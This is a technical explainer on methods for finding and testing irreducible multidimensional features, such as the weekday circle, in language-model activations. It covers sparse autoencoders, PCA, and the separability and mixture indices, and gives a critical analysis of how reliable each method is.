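# Methods for discovering and testing irreducible multidimensional features in neural networks

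## Features, subspaces and sparse autoencoders

A neural network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers stand for which concepts. They have mostly looked for concepts that each lie along a single direction, such as one for positive sentiment or one for text about dogs. Some concepts do not seem to fit on a single line. The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. A concept represented across several dimensions like this is a multidimensional feature, and it is irreducible if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into simpler features. Several methods exist for finding and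 testing such features, but all of them can produce shapes that result more from the method than from the network.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a vector, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation has $d$ entries, where $d$ is typically in the thousands, so it is a point in $d$-dimensional space.

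The usual starting assumption is the linear representation hypothesis: each concept has its own direction in that space, and an activation is the sum of the directions for whatever concepts the text involves. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims inside it. Linear representation means that the activation for a text $\ell$ has the form

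$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i ,$$

where the feature $z_i(\ell)$ is a number (how far the text is about dogs, say) and $a_i$ is a fixed vector. Linear accessibility means that one can read the number back by taking the inner product of the activation with another fixed vector, the probe $b_i$, so that $\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle \approx z_i(\ell)$. Neither claim makes the feature itself simple. Working out whether a text is about dogs may take many non-linear steps, and only the map from the features to the activation is linear.

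A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The network compresses an input $x$ of five features into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct the input as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where the function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

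In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the read-outs for the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values and a small negative bias $b$ removes the 0.31s, so the pentagon works when only one feature is active. Interference, as Elhage and colleagues call it, becomes a serious problem when several features are active together, which seldom happens if features are sparse.

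The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension $d$. Suppose that no text activates more than $k$ of the $m$ features, each with strength at most 1, and that any two directions overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$. Then the total interference on any read-out stays below $\epsilon$. Garg and colleagues apply this argument to random vectors to prove that a $d$ of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store and read the features linearly, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. Their result shows that a network has room for superposition, but not that a trained language model uses it. Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

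### Sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has $m$ units, called latents, with $m$ usually well above $d$. An encoder matrix $E$ followed by ReLU gives each latent a strength, and a decoder matrix $D$ adds up one vector per active latent, scaled by that strength. Column $i$ of $D$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, training looks for the $E$ and $D$ that minimise

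$$\sum_{x}\Big[\,\lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0\Big].$$

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation $x$. The other term counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. The count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. In practice, researchers either replace it with a penalty that has a useful gradient or drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each input. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) keep the 128 strongest latents per input in their largest SAE, which has 131,072 latents in total.

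Because of the ReLU, a latent can add its decoder direction but never subtract it. Without a constant offset, two latents can therefore cover only a wedge of a plane, and a full circle around the origin takes at least three. The sparsity penalty pushes the number higher, because many latents that each cover a short stretch of the circle alone incur a smaller penalty per input than two that must both be active everywhere. An SAE therefore tends to spread a circular feature over a group of latents, and the search for multidimensional features largely becomes a search for the right groups. Similar decoder directions can suggest a group, but Garg and colleagues give a reason for some caution. Linear reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors, but those vectors may be highly correlated with one another even when the features are unrelated.

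Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older and simpler. Take $n$ activations, subtract their mean $\mu$, and find the unit vector $v$ along which the values $v \cdot (x - \mu)$ have the greatest variance. That is the first principal component. The next component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on down. All of them are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

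$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} (x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top ,$$

and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. PCA costs little, and a scatter plot of two components is the commonest picture in this literature.

PCA gives at most $d$ directions, makes them all perpendicular, and ranks them by variance on whatever data the researcher supplies. The directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the most meaningful. In the group of GPT-2 latents for weekdays, the largest component tracks intensity, and the circle appears in components two and three; Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole cloud as a cone. A plot of only the top two components could easily have missed the circle. PCA's directions also depend heavily on the data. When Peng and colleagues fitted PCA and SAEs to text collections with different contents, between 26% and 59% of SAE decoder directions had a close match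 in the SAE for another collection. At most 15% of principal components had such a match, with a median of 1%.

### Lines, planes and circles

Number the weekdays from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and write $\alpha$ for the number. An ideal weekday circle adds to the activation the vector

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right) v + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right) w ,$$

where $v$ and $w$ are two fixed perpendicular directions. A one-dimensional feature would be a single number times a single vector. Latitude and longitude would take two numbers and two vectors, and since the two numbers can vary more or less freely, the points would fill out a patch of a flat plane. Weekdays also need two vectors, but their two coordinates are not free: the squares of the cosine and the sine always sum to 1, which keeps every point on a curve.

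A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because a single angle fixes a position on it, but it needs a flat two-dimensional subspace to hold it. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a spherical representation of the positions of stars in the night sky. A sphere has two intrinsic dimensions and needs a three-dimensional subspace. Researchers usually call such curved, low-dimensional shapes "manifolds", but they use the word loosely. In mathematics a manifold is continuous, whereas the weekday tokens that Engels and colleagues plotted form seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues concede in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

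Whether the weekday circle counts as "linear" depends on the definition, and an early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues started a debate about this. The circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a fixed plane, the plane's contribution adds to the rest of the activation, and a linear probe can read off both coordinates. But no single direction represents the weekdays in order. Projecting the circle onto the line through Monday and the circle's center puts Tuesday at the same point as Sunday, Wednesday at the same point as Saturday, and Thursday at the same point as Friday. Doubling Monday's vector does not give another day, and the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is inside the circle, where there is no day. The title of their paper denies only that all features are one-dimensional, not that activations are sums of features.

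### Shape, irreducibility and use

A report of a multidimensional feature may include any of three claims. The first is that the activations for some set of inputs lie on a particular shape, such as a circle or a sphere. The second is that this shape is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into independent parts, as a feature combining latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as a feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog would. The third is that the network's later computation depends on where an activation lies on the shape.

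A clear geometric shape, irreducibility and use by the network can easily occur without one another. The pentagon in the toy model is a ring of five directions in a plane, and a plot of the activations would show five evenly spaced spokes. But the five features are unrelated, and they form a ring only because the network has fewer dimensions than features. GPT-2 has a weekday circle that scores well on tests of irreducibility, but when Engels and colleagues gave it 49 questions of the form "two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, against 31 for Mistral 7B. GPT-2 may use the circle for something else, but these results are no evidence that it does. Engels and colleagues also cite other researchers' earlier finding of a U-shaped curve for the numbers from 0 to 100, which turned out to have no causal role. A network could well rely on a plane of latitude and longitude that is two separate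 features.

Different methods support different claims about a feature. Clustering latents only proposes candidates. Researchers study a candidate's shape with PCA plots, t-SNE and UMAP maps, persistent homology (which counts loops and holes), and curves fitted to labelled data. Null models show how often a similar shape appears in data without the underlying structure. Separability and mixture tests assess irreducibility; Engels and colleagues point out that their definitions of irreducibility are purely statistical and do not involve intervening on the network. To test whether the network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

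Even an intervention can leave a feature's shape uncertain. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B from one centroid to another, for example from the mean "Wednesday" activation towards the mean "Thursday" one, and the model's outputs changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the region matters to the output, but one would expect the same smooth change if Wednesday and Thursday each had their own direction.

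### The dispute over the basic unit

The work above assumes that SAEs are a sensible place to start, which researchers began to dispute openly in 2026. Part of the dispute is about neurons, the individual units inside a layer's MLP block (the part that applies a non-linear function to each of many weighted sums). Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated inputs, which superposition would explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert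 blocks of a related model on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published within weeks, applied the same 2.9% budget to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons that a token needs falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each one is clean, that is a lot of neurons to interpret.

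The neuron argument may matter less for multidimensional features than it seems to. The GPT-2 circles come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has no neurons, and rotating all its coordinates would leave the model equivalent if the surrounding weights were adjusted to undo the rotation. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, a model can have interpretable neurons even when features overlap in its residual stream.

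The disagreement over whether features are atomic directions or manifolds bears more directly on the search for multidimensional features. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that activations are built from a fixed set of atomic directions, with at most $K$ used for each input. They prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of these directions, no other set that reconstructs the activations exactly is sparser, and any such set with fewer directions must use at least twice as many for some inputs. Larger SAEs should then keep the common directions that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. About 70% of the decoder directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in each of five larger SAEs. This is impressive, given how often researchers have described SAE latents as unstable, but the test covered only two text-embedding models and no residual streams.

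Bhalla and colleagues propose the manifold as the basic unit. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, each on its own manifold, and the ordinary linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. Instability across training runs is expected under this model, because many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well and each run learns one of them.

A circle in a plot is not enough to tell the two pictures apart, because any curve in a two-dimensional subspace is also a sum of two directions with correlated strengths. Peng and colleagues argue that such correlations are enough to produce the manifolds that others have seen. Their theory predicts that clusters of similar decoder directions are mixtures of atoms and should break up as SAEs grow. For latents that detect two-letter word beginnings such as "ap" and "ad", the median cosine similarity fell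 from 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. If weekday latents behaved the same way, grouping latents by direction would work less well in larger SAEs. But word beginnings form a hierarchy, not a circle, so the result may not carry over to weekdays.

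## Testing whether a feature can be split

Any two-dimensional feature is a sum of two one-dimensional ones, so a split is only informative if the pieces must meet some condition. Engels and colleagues require them to be statistically independent or never to occur together. They measure this with two numbers, the separability index and the mixture index, which can be computed for thousands of candidates. The indices are a reasonable first filter but far from a proof of irreducibility, since even under ideal conditions they can't distinguish a ring of weekdays from seven unrelated tokens.

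### The definition

Engels and colleagues define a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function $f$ that maps a subset of inputs, on which the feature is active, to points in $d_f$-dimensional space. For example, the function that maps each integer token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on integer tokens. Running text inputs $t$ through the model gives a cloud of points $f(t)$ with a probability distribution $p$, and the rest of the definition concerns this cloud.

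Now rotate and shift the cloud:

$$f \;\mapsto\; Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $R$ is an orthonormal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), $c$ is a fixed vector, $a$ is the first $k$ coordinates of the result and $b$ is the rest. The feature is separable if, for some $R$, $c$ and $k$, the two parts are independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

It is a mixture if some share $w$ of the points, strictly between 0 and 1, lies exactly at $b=0$ while the rest lie elsewhere:

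$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

where $\delta(b)$ puts all its probability at $b=0$ and the two terms do not overlap. A feature is reducible if it is separable or a mixture.

Latitude and longitude are the standard example of a separable feature. Every place has both, so they always occur together, but knowing a place's latitude does not help much in guessing its longitude. Engels and colleagues do not count such features as irreducible because the two coordinates are separate facts.

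Dog breeds are an example of a mixture. Suppose that each breed has its own direction and that a token refers to one breed at a time. The poodle coordinate $b$ is zero for every other breed, so $w$ is the share of dog tokens that aren't about poodles. Splitting off poodles, then beagles, and so on eventually leaves only one-dimensional features. A truly multidimensional feature should spread over its whole space, so if many of its points lie in a flat part of that space, that part is probably a simpler feature.

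The mixture condition also fixes a problem with the separability condition. The distribution $p$ covers only the tokens on which the feature is active, which can make unrelated features look dependent. For example, if two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, then among the tokens where at least one is active, the absence of one implies the presence of the other, and their mutual information is nearly one bit. Under the separability condition alone, this pair would count as irreducible. But nearly half of the remaining points have $b=0$ exactly, so the pair is a mixture and therefore reducible.

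Neither condition rules out two distinct features that usually occur together with related strengths. If a model had one direction for how formal a text is and another for how technical it is, their strengths would be neither independent nor exclusive, so the pair would normally pass as one irreducible feature. The exception is a Gaussian cloud, which is always separable because some rotation removes the correlation between its coordinates, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent.

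The exact definition is too strict for weekdays, however. If each of the seven weekday clusters is shrunk to a point, a line through any two points contains two sevenths of the probability and misses the rest, so the ring counts as a mixture. Letting the intensity vary turns each point into a ray from the center, but a line along one ray still contains a seventh of the probability. A continuous circle satisfies the definition because no line contains more than a negligible share of it. Engels and colleagues accept that real features may not meet the conditions exactly, so they measure degrees of reducibility instead.

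### Computing the two indices

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all the ways of making the split:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b).$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one part of the feature helps predict the other. It is zero only if the parts are independent, so a low index means the feature is close to separable.

In two dimensions a single angle describes every rotation, so Engels and colleagues simply try 1,000 of them. They first subtract the mean, rescale the cloud so that the root-mean-square distance from its center is $\sqrt2$, and clip it to a 6 by 6 square. At each angle they sort the points into a 40 by 40 grid. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of points in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $r_i$ and $s_j$ are the shares in that whole row and that whole column, the estimate in bits is

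$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{r_i\,s_j}.$$

The lowest of the 1,000 values is the index.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \mathbb{P}\Big(\,|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\,\Big).$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction of the band, the number $c$ sets its position, and $\epsilon$, usually 0.1, sets its width relative to the typical size of $v\cdot f + c$. A high index means the feature is close to a mixture.

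A point is either inside the band or outside it, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Engels and colleagues therefore soften the edges with a sigmoid function $\sigma$ and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac1T\left(\epsilon - \frac{|v\cdot f + c|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}}\right)\right)\right].$$

The test lowers the temperature $T$ from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps, which gradually sharpens the band's edges, and then counts the points inside the final band. This took about a minute per toy dataset on an ordinary processor.

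Computational errors in both indices mostly make features look more irreducible than they are. The mixture index is a maximum, so a search that misses the best band gives too low a value. The separability index is too high when there are few points, because random gaps in a sparse grid look like dependence. For example, two independent coordinates, each spread evenly, fill roughly 23 rows and 23 columns of the 40 by 40 grid. The spurious mutual information is about 0.04 bits with 10,000 points, which hardly matters, but about 0.4 bits with 1,000 points. Candidates that are active on few tokens are therefore more likely to look irreducible when they aren't.

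An error of 0.4 bits is large compared with the differences that Engels and colleagues interpret. In their synthetic tests, one cloud had 64% of its points in the best band and a separability index of 0.37 bits. They describe it as a likely mixture with a "medium" separability index. A second cloud had 18% in the band and a high separability index, and it looked irreducible. A third had 8% in the band and a separability index below 0.5 bits, so it was probably separable. The fourth also had an index below 0.5 bits, with 26% in the band. They call it irreducible in the plot's heading, but a likely mixture and likely separable in the caption. The discrepancy may be a slip, but there is no agreed cutoff for deciding which description is right.

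### What ideal shapes score

A perfect circle gives a sense of scale. Take points spread evenly around a unit circle, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Projected onto any direction, they have a mean square of 1/2, so a band centered at distance $t$ from the middle has a half-width of $0.1\sqrt{1/2+t^2}$. A band through the center has a half-width of 0.071 and contains

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.071) \approx 4.5\%$$

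of the points. Moving the band outwards helps in two ways: the band gets wider, and the circle runs more nearly parallel to it. The best band just reaches the edge of the circle, where

$$t + 0.1\sqrt{\tfrac12 + t^2} = 1 .$$

This gives $t \approx 0.887$ and a half-width of about 0.113. The band covers an arc of about 79°, or 22% of the circle.

A perfect circle has a mixture index of about 22%, slightly below the fourth synthetic cloud's 26%. A Gaussian cloud has a mixture index of only 8%, although it is always separable. A low mixture index therefore doesn't indicate a ring, and only the separability index rules out shapeless clouds. For a continuous circle, the separability index grows without limit as the bins shrink. On the 40 by 40 grid, with no noise, it is about 2.5 bits.

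The weekdays form seven clusters, however, and not a continuous circle. Suppose that all seven are equally common, that each is a single point with no noise, and that the bins are fine enough to separate any two different coordinates. At most angles no two points share a coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the day, and the mutual information is $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. Whenever a pair lines up on one axis, that axis no longer distinguishes them, and the mutual information falls by 2/7 of a bit. A regular heptagon has axes of symmetry along which three pairs line up at once, while nothing lines up on the perpendicular axis. Its separability index is therefore

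$$\log_2 7 - \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 1.95 \text{ bits}.$$

For seven points in general position, only one pair can line up at a time, and the index is $\log_2 7 - 2/7 \approx 2.52$ bits. By this index, scattered tokens are therefore less separable than the ring. In both cases, a thin band can contain at most two of the seven points, or 29%, provided that no three of the scattered points fit in one.

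| Noise-free cloud | Separability index | Mixture index ($\epsilon=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 bits | 8% |
| Continuous circle | no limit (about 2.5 bits on the 40 by 40 grid) | 22% |
| Regular heptagon | 1.95 bits | 29% |
| Seven points in general position | 2.52 bits | 29% |

In this ideal case, neither index distinguishes the ring from the scattered points. In real data, either index may favor the ring, but only because of where the scattered points happen to fall. On the 40 by 40 grid, the heptagon keeps its 1.95 bits, but scattered points that nearly line up also share bins, which lowers their separability index, possibly below the heptagon's. Three scattered points may also fall in one band, which raises their mixture index to 43%. Independent noise lowers the separability index of both the ring and the scattered points.

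Both indices are also computed without labels. Shuffling the weekday names around the heptagon would not change either score, even though the plot is convincing because the days appear in calendar order.

Clusters on a ring can also cause errors in other methods based on mutual information. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to capture the information two variables share. The estimate was too high for eight clusters on a ring, and the size of the error depended on the number of clusters. The paper conjectures that the estimator divides the data into patches and treats each one separately.

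### Candidates with more than two dimensions

The 1,000-angle sweep is practical only because a single angle specifies a rotation in a plane. Choosing how to split five dimensions into two and three takes six parameters, so the same resolution would need $10^{18}$ rotations. A five-dimensional grid with 40 bins per axis would have about 100 million cells, nearly all of them empty. The mixture index would be easier to extend, since gradient descent can search for a band in any number of dimensions.

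Engels and colleagues instead project each candidate onto planes of neighboring principal components, from the first and second through the fourth and fifth. They compute both indices in each plane and average each index across the planes, which they describe as a tractable approximation to their definition.

Averaging over planes is a fairly rough approximation to measuring the full space. Every band in a plane is also a band in the full space, so the average can only understate the full mixture index. The average can overstate or understate the separability index. A circle combined with an unrelated third coordinate is separable as a whole but looks irreducible in the circle's plane. Three coordinates can also depend on one another jointly even when every plane looks separable.

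Testing a feature in a plane can give a very different result from testing it in the full space. For example, if seven equally common dog breeds have perpendicular directions of equal length, a flat band in the full space can contain six breeds and leave out the seventh. The mixture index is then 86%, so the feature is clearly a mixture. But some planes show the same seven points as a regular heptagon, with an index of 29%. PCA could select one of these planes, because the points have equal variance in all six dimensions they span. Testing in the full space has its own problem, because it would classify the weekdays as a mixture too if their tight clusters varied appreciably in all six dimensions that seven points can span.

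There is some reason to hope that most features have few dimensions anyway. Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sum of irreducible features, each in its own subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. They prove that a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{\,C\delta^2 d/d_{\max}^2}$$

such subspaces, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of dimensions per feature, $\delta$ is the overlap allowed between subspaces and $C$ is a constant. The number is still exponential in $d$, but it shrinks quickly as features gain dimensions. If this bound is close to the truth, a network has a strong incentive to keep its features small. The upper bound that they prove is exponentially larger, though, so it may not be.

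### Scores for 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents

Engels and colleagues applied the averaged indices to 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents with similar decoder directions. For each cluster they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone, leaving out any token on which none of them was active. They then ranked the clusters by

$$S \times (1 - M_{0.1}).$$

The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye after looking through about 500 clusters, so the score agrees fairly well with visual inspection. Inspecting only the top 3% of clusters by score would have found all three. The weekdays ranked high even though their circle appears in only one of the four planes averaged to produce their score.

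For the second ranking, Engels and colleagues sorted the clusters on each index separately and gave each cluster the smaller of its two positions. The weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months dropped to 105th. Engels and colleagues describe the product of the two indices as just one of many possible scores, and there is no principled reason to prefer it.

It is also unclear what the other high-scoring clusters are. When Engels and colleagues colored the points of the top clusters by token, every plot showed a clear pattern, as one would expect if clumps of ordinary tokens can score as well as a ring. For the ideal points above, the product is 1.80 for the scattered tokens and 1.39 for the heptagon. But some of these clusters may be real multidimensional features that nobody has managed to interpret, and the authors say they can't rule this out. The ranks also don't show how often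 data without such features would score as highly, which null models could estimate.

### A definition based on interventions

The same authors also considered a definition that depends on what the model does with a feature and not on the shape of a cloud. Choose a set of prompts, such as the 49 weekday questions. Let $x^j$ be the activation for prompt $j$, let $M$ be the remaining layers of the model, and let $h$ extract an answer from the output, such as the weekday with the highest score. A projection $P$ onto a subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts $j$ and $j'$,

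$$h\big(M((I-P)\,x^{j} + P\,x^{j'})\big) = h\big(M(x^{j'})\big).$$

In other words, if one replaces only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, the model switches to the other prompt's answer. The representation space is minimal if no space of fewer dimensions has this property. A minimal space with more than one dimension is a multidimensional representation. It is reducible if it consists of two perpendicular representation spaces, $P_1$ and $P_2$, whose outputs one can compute separately and add without changing the answer:

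$$h\big(M(P_1x^j) + M(P_2x^j)\big) = h\big(M(P_1x^j + P_2x^j)\big).$$

This definition is closer to what most researchers want to know, since a shape that the model ignores would fail it. The paper doesn't use it as the main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts and so can't find features nobody has thought of. It is also strict, since the swap has to work for every pair. It doesn't determine the feature's shape either, since a minimal space of two dimensions could contain a ring or seven scattered points.

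### Independent subspaces and exclusive features

Statisticians had a notion of irreducibility long before researchers applied one to language models. Independent subspace analysis divides data into groups of coordinates that are independent of one another. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis defines a random vector as irreducible if it contains no lower-dimensional independent component. For data with a finite covariance and no Gaussian component, Theis proves that the division into irreducible parts is unique, apart from the order of the parts and the choice of coordinates within each. Gaussian components must stay in one block because any rotation of two uncorrelated ones, scaled to equal variance, gives another independent pair. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* also makes irreducibility the key condition for uniqueness.

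Theis allows any invertible linear map, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. Rotations are enough only if the data have first been whitened, or rescaled to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Engels and colleagues rescale the cloud as a whole but do not whiten it. If two independent features vary evenly over the same range and their directions are 60° apart, no rotation separates them. Their separability index is about 0.36 bits, although an invertible map would bring it to zero. Features like these are likely to occur in clusters of latents with similar decoder directions. Whitening each plane first would take little compute and would not change the mixture index.

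One shortcut from statistics for higher dimensions is to find one-dimensional components first and then group those that belong together. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006) proves that this works under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that a two-dimensional part looks the same after a quarter turn. A uniform circle and a regular twelve-sided ring of months meet this condition, but a seven-sided ring of weekdays does not. The shortcut might still work for weekdays, because the conditions are not necessary.

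Theis's definition has no mixture condition. Mutually exclusive features are strongly dependent, since the presence of one guarantees the absence of the others, so under this definition "breed of dog" is a single irreducible feature. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, make a similar choice for neural networks. They treat a set of mutually exclusive features as something like a variable in a program, which takes one value at a time, and equate each such set with one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. But mutually exclusive features are a standard example of a mixture, so on a strict reading of Engels and colleagues' definition these sets are reducible.

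Huang and Hahn argue that features that never occur together can share a few dimensions in superposition, while features that often occur together need perpendicular directions. They trained a toy model with 12 dimensions and 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. In the trained model, the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces, and each group's features were in superposition within its own subspace.

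To find such subspaces in a real model, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It finds each activation's nearest neighbor within each block and adjusts the rotation to reduce the distances between them. If a block contains a single exclusive group, its points lie along a few lines and have close neighbors. If it combines parts of two groups, the points spread over an area and their neighbors are farther away. The method periodically estimates the mutual information between blocks and merges those that remain strongly dependent. It searches the whole space for separable parts at once, without an SAE.

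Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2. They replaced one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents, as in Engels and colleagues' work, and 0.21 to 0.38 for simpler baselines. Training took about two hours on one H100 GPU for a single location in GPT-2 Small, and about eight hours in models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters.

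This is good evidence that independence is a useful guide to a model's variables. But the blocks in language models started at 32 dimensions and could only grow, so the method could not isolate the two-dimensional plane that represents weekdays. Huang and Hahn also tried to minimize mutual information directly, training a neural network to estimate it while optimizing the rotation to reduce it. The mutual information hardly fell, according to an independent estimate. A full search for the separability index in many dimensions might have the same problem.

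Definitions based on mixtures are also hard to test. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) uses another standard definition, in which a distribution $F$ is irreducible with respect to $H$ if $F$ is not a blend containing any positive share of $H$. When the components are hidden, the paper assumes irreducibility rather than testing it directly, whereas independence has consequences that one can check in a sample. The mixture index has a milder version of this problem. Engels and colleagues can observe the cloud, but no finite sample can show that a line contains exactly zero probability, and the result always depends on how wide a band they allow.

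### Continuity as a criterion

In informal notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah discusses the work of Engels and colleagues. He asks what distinguishes a multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together, and thinks it plausible that any multidimensional feature can be understood as such a collection. He considers continuity the better reason to treat it as one object. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a single continuous feature.

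The continuity criterion uses the meaning of the labels, which neither index uses. Seven unrelated tokens, for example, would have no meaningful points between them. Engels and colleagues ran a version of this check on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Monday", and the points shifted towards the neighboring days. Their definition does not require continuity, but they note that continuity would lower the mixture index.

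Olah also requires a stronger version of a feature to be the same point scaled up. Each point on the shape then becomes a ray from the origin, and a change in meaning is a change in angle. The cone in GPT-2's weekday cluster fits this description. A two-dimensional test does not separate variation in strength from variation in meaning, so a spread of strengths may change both indices even if the weekdays' directions stay the same.

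Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids the question of reducibility by starting from a labelled concept, such as a date or a place. Modell models an activation as the concept's contribution plus everything else, and assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the data, though its own coordinates may depend on one another in any way. Even under this assumption, the one-dimensional features that make up the concept's contribution are defined only up to a rotation. Researchers can therefore use the labels to look for the concept's subspace, but not to determine which axes inside it, if any, have a special role in the model.

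## Grouping latents by decoder direction

Modell's method starts from a labelled concept, so it can only examine concepts a researcher already has in mind. Engels and colleagues looked for candidates without labels by clustering the decoder directions of an SAE. Since an SAE tends to spread a circle over many latents, a group of similar directions may indicate the circle's plane. Their method found weekdays and months in two language models, but it found very few other readable shapes, and most of its clusters are probably not multidimensional features.

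### Why a circle attracts many latents

When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents on points from a single circle, both latents had to be active on every point, and the SAE needed a constant offset to shift the result into place. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active on each point. The second arrangement has a lower sparsity penalty. Latents on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine similarity of −1, but neighbors are similar, so linking each latent to its neighbors connects the whole circle.

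Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of latents. Take a feature that fills out at least a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d_i$ dimensions, and allow at most $k < d_i$ active latents per input. To keep every reconstruction within a distance $\varepsilon$, an SAE needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k}$$

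latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent at a time, the exponent is 1. For example, keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced latents, with neighbors 11° apart and a cosine of 0.98. In four dimensions the exponent is 3, so halving the error multiplies the bound by eight.

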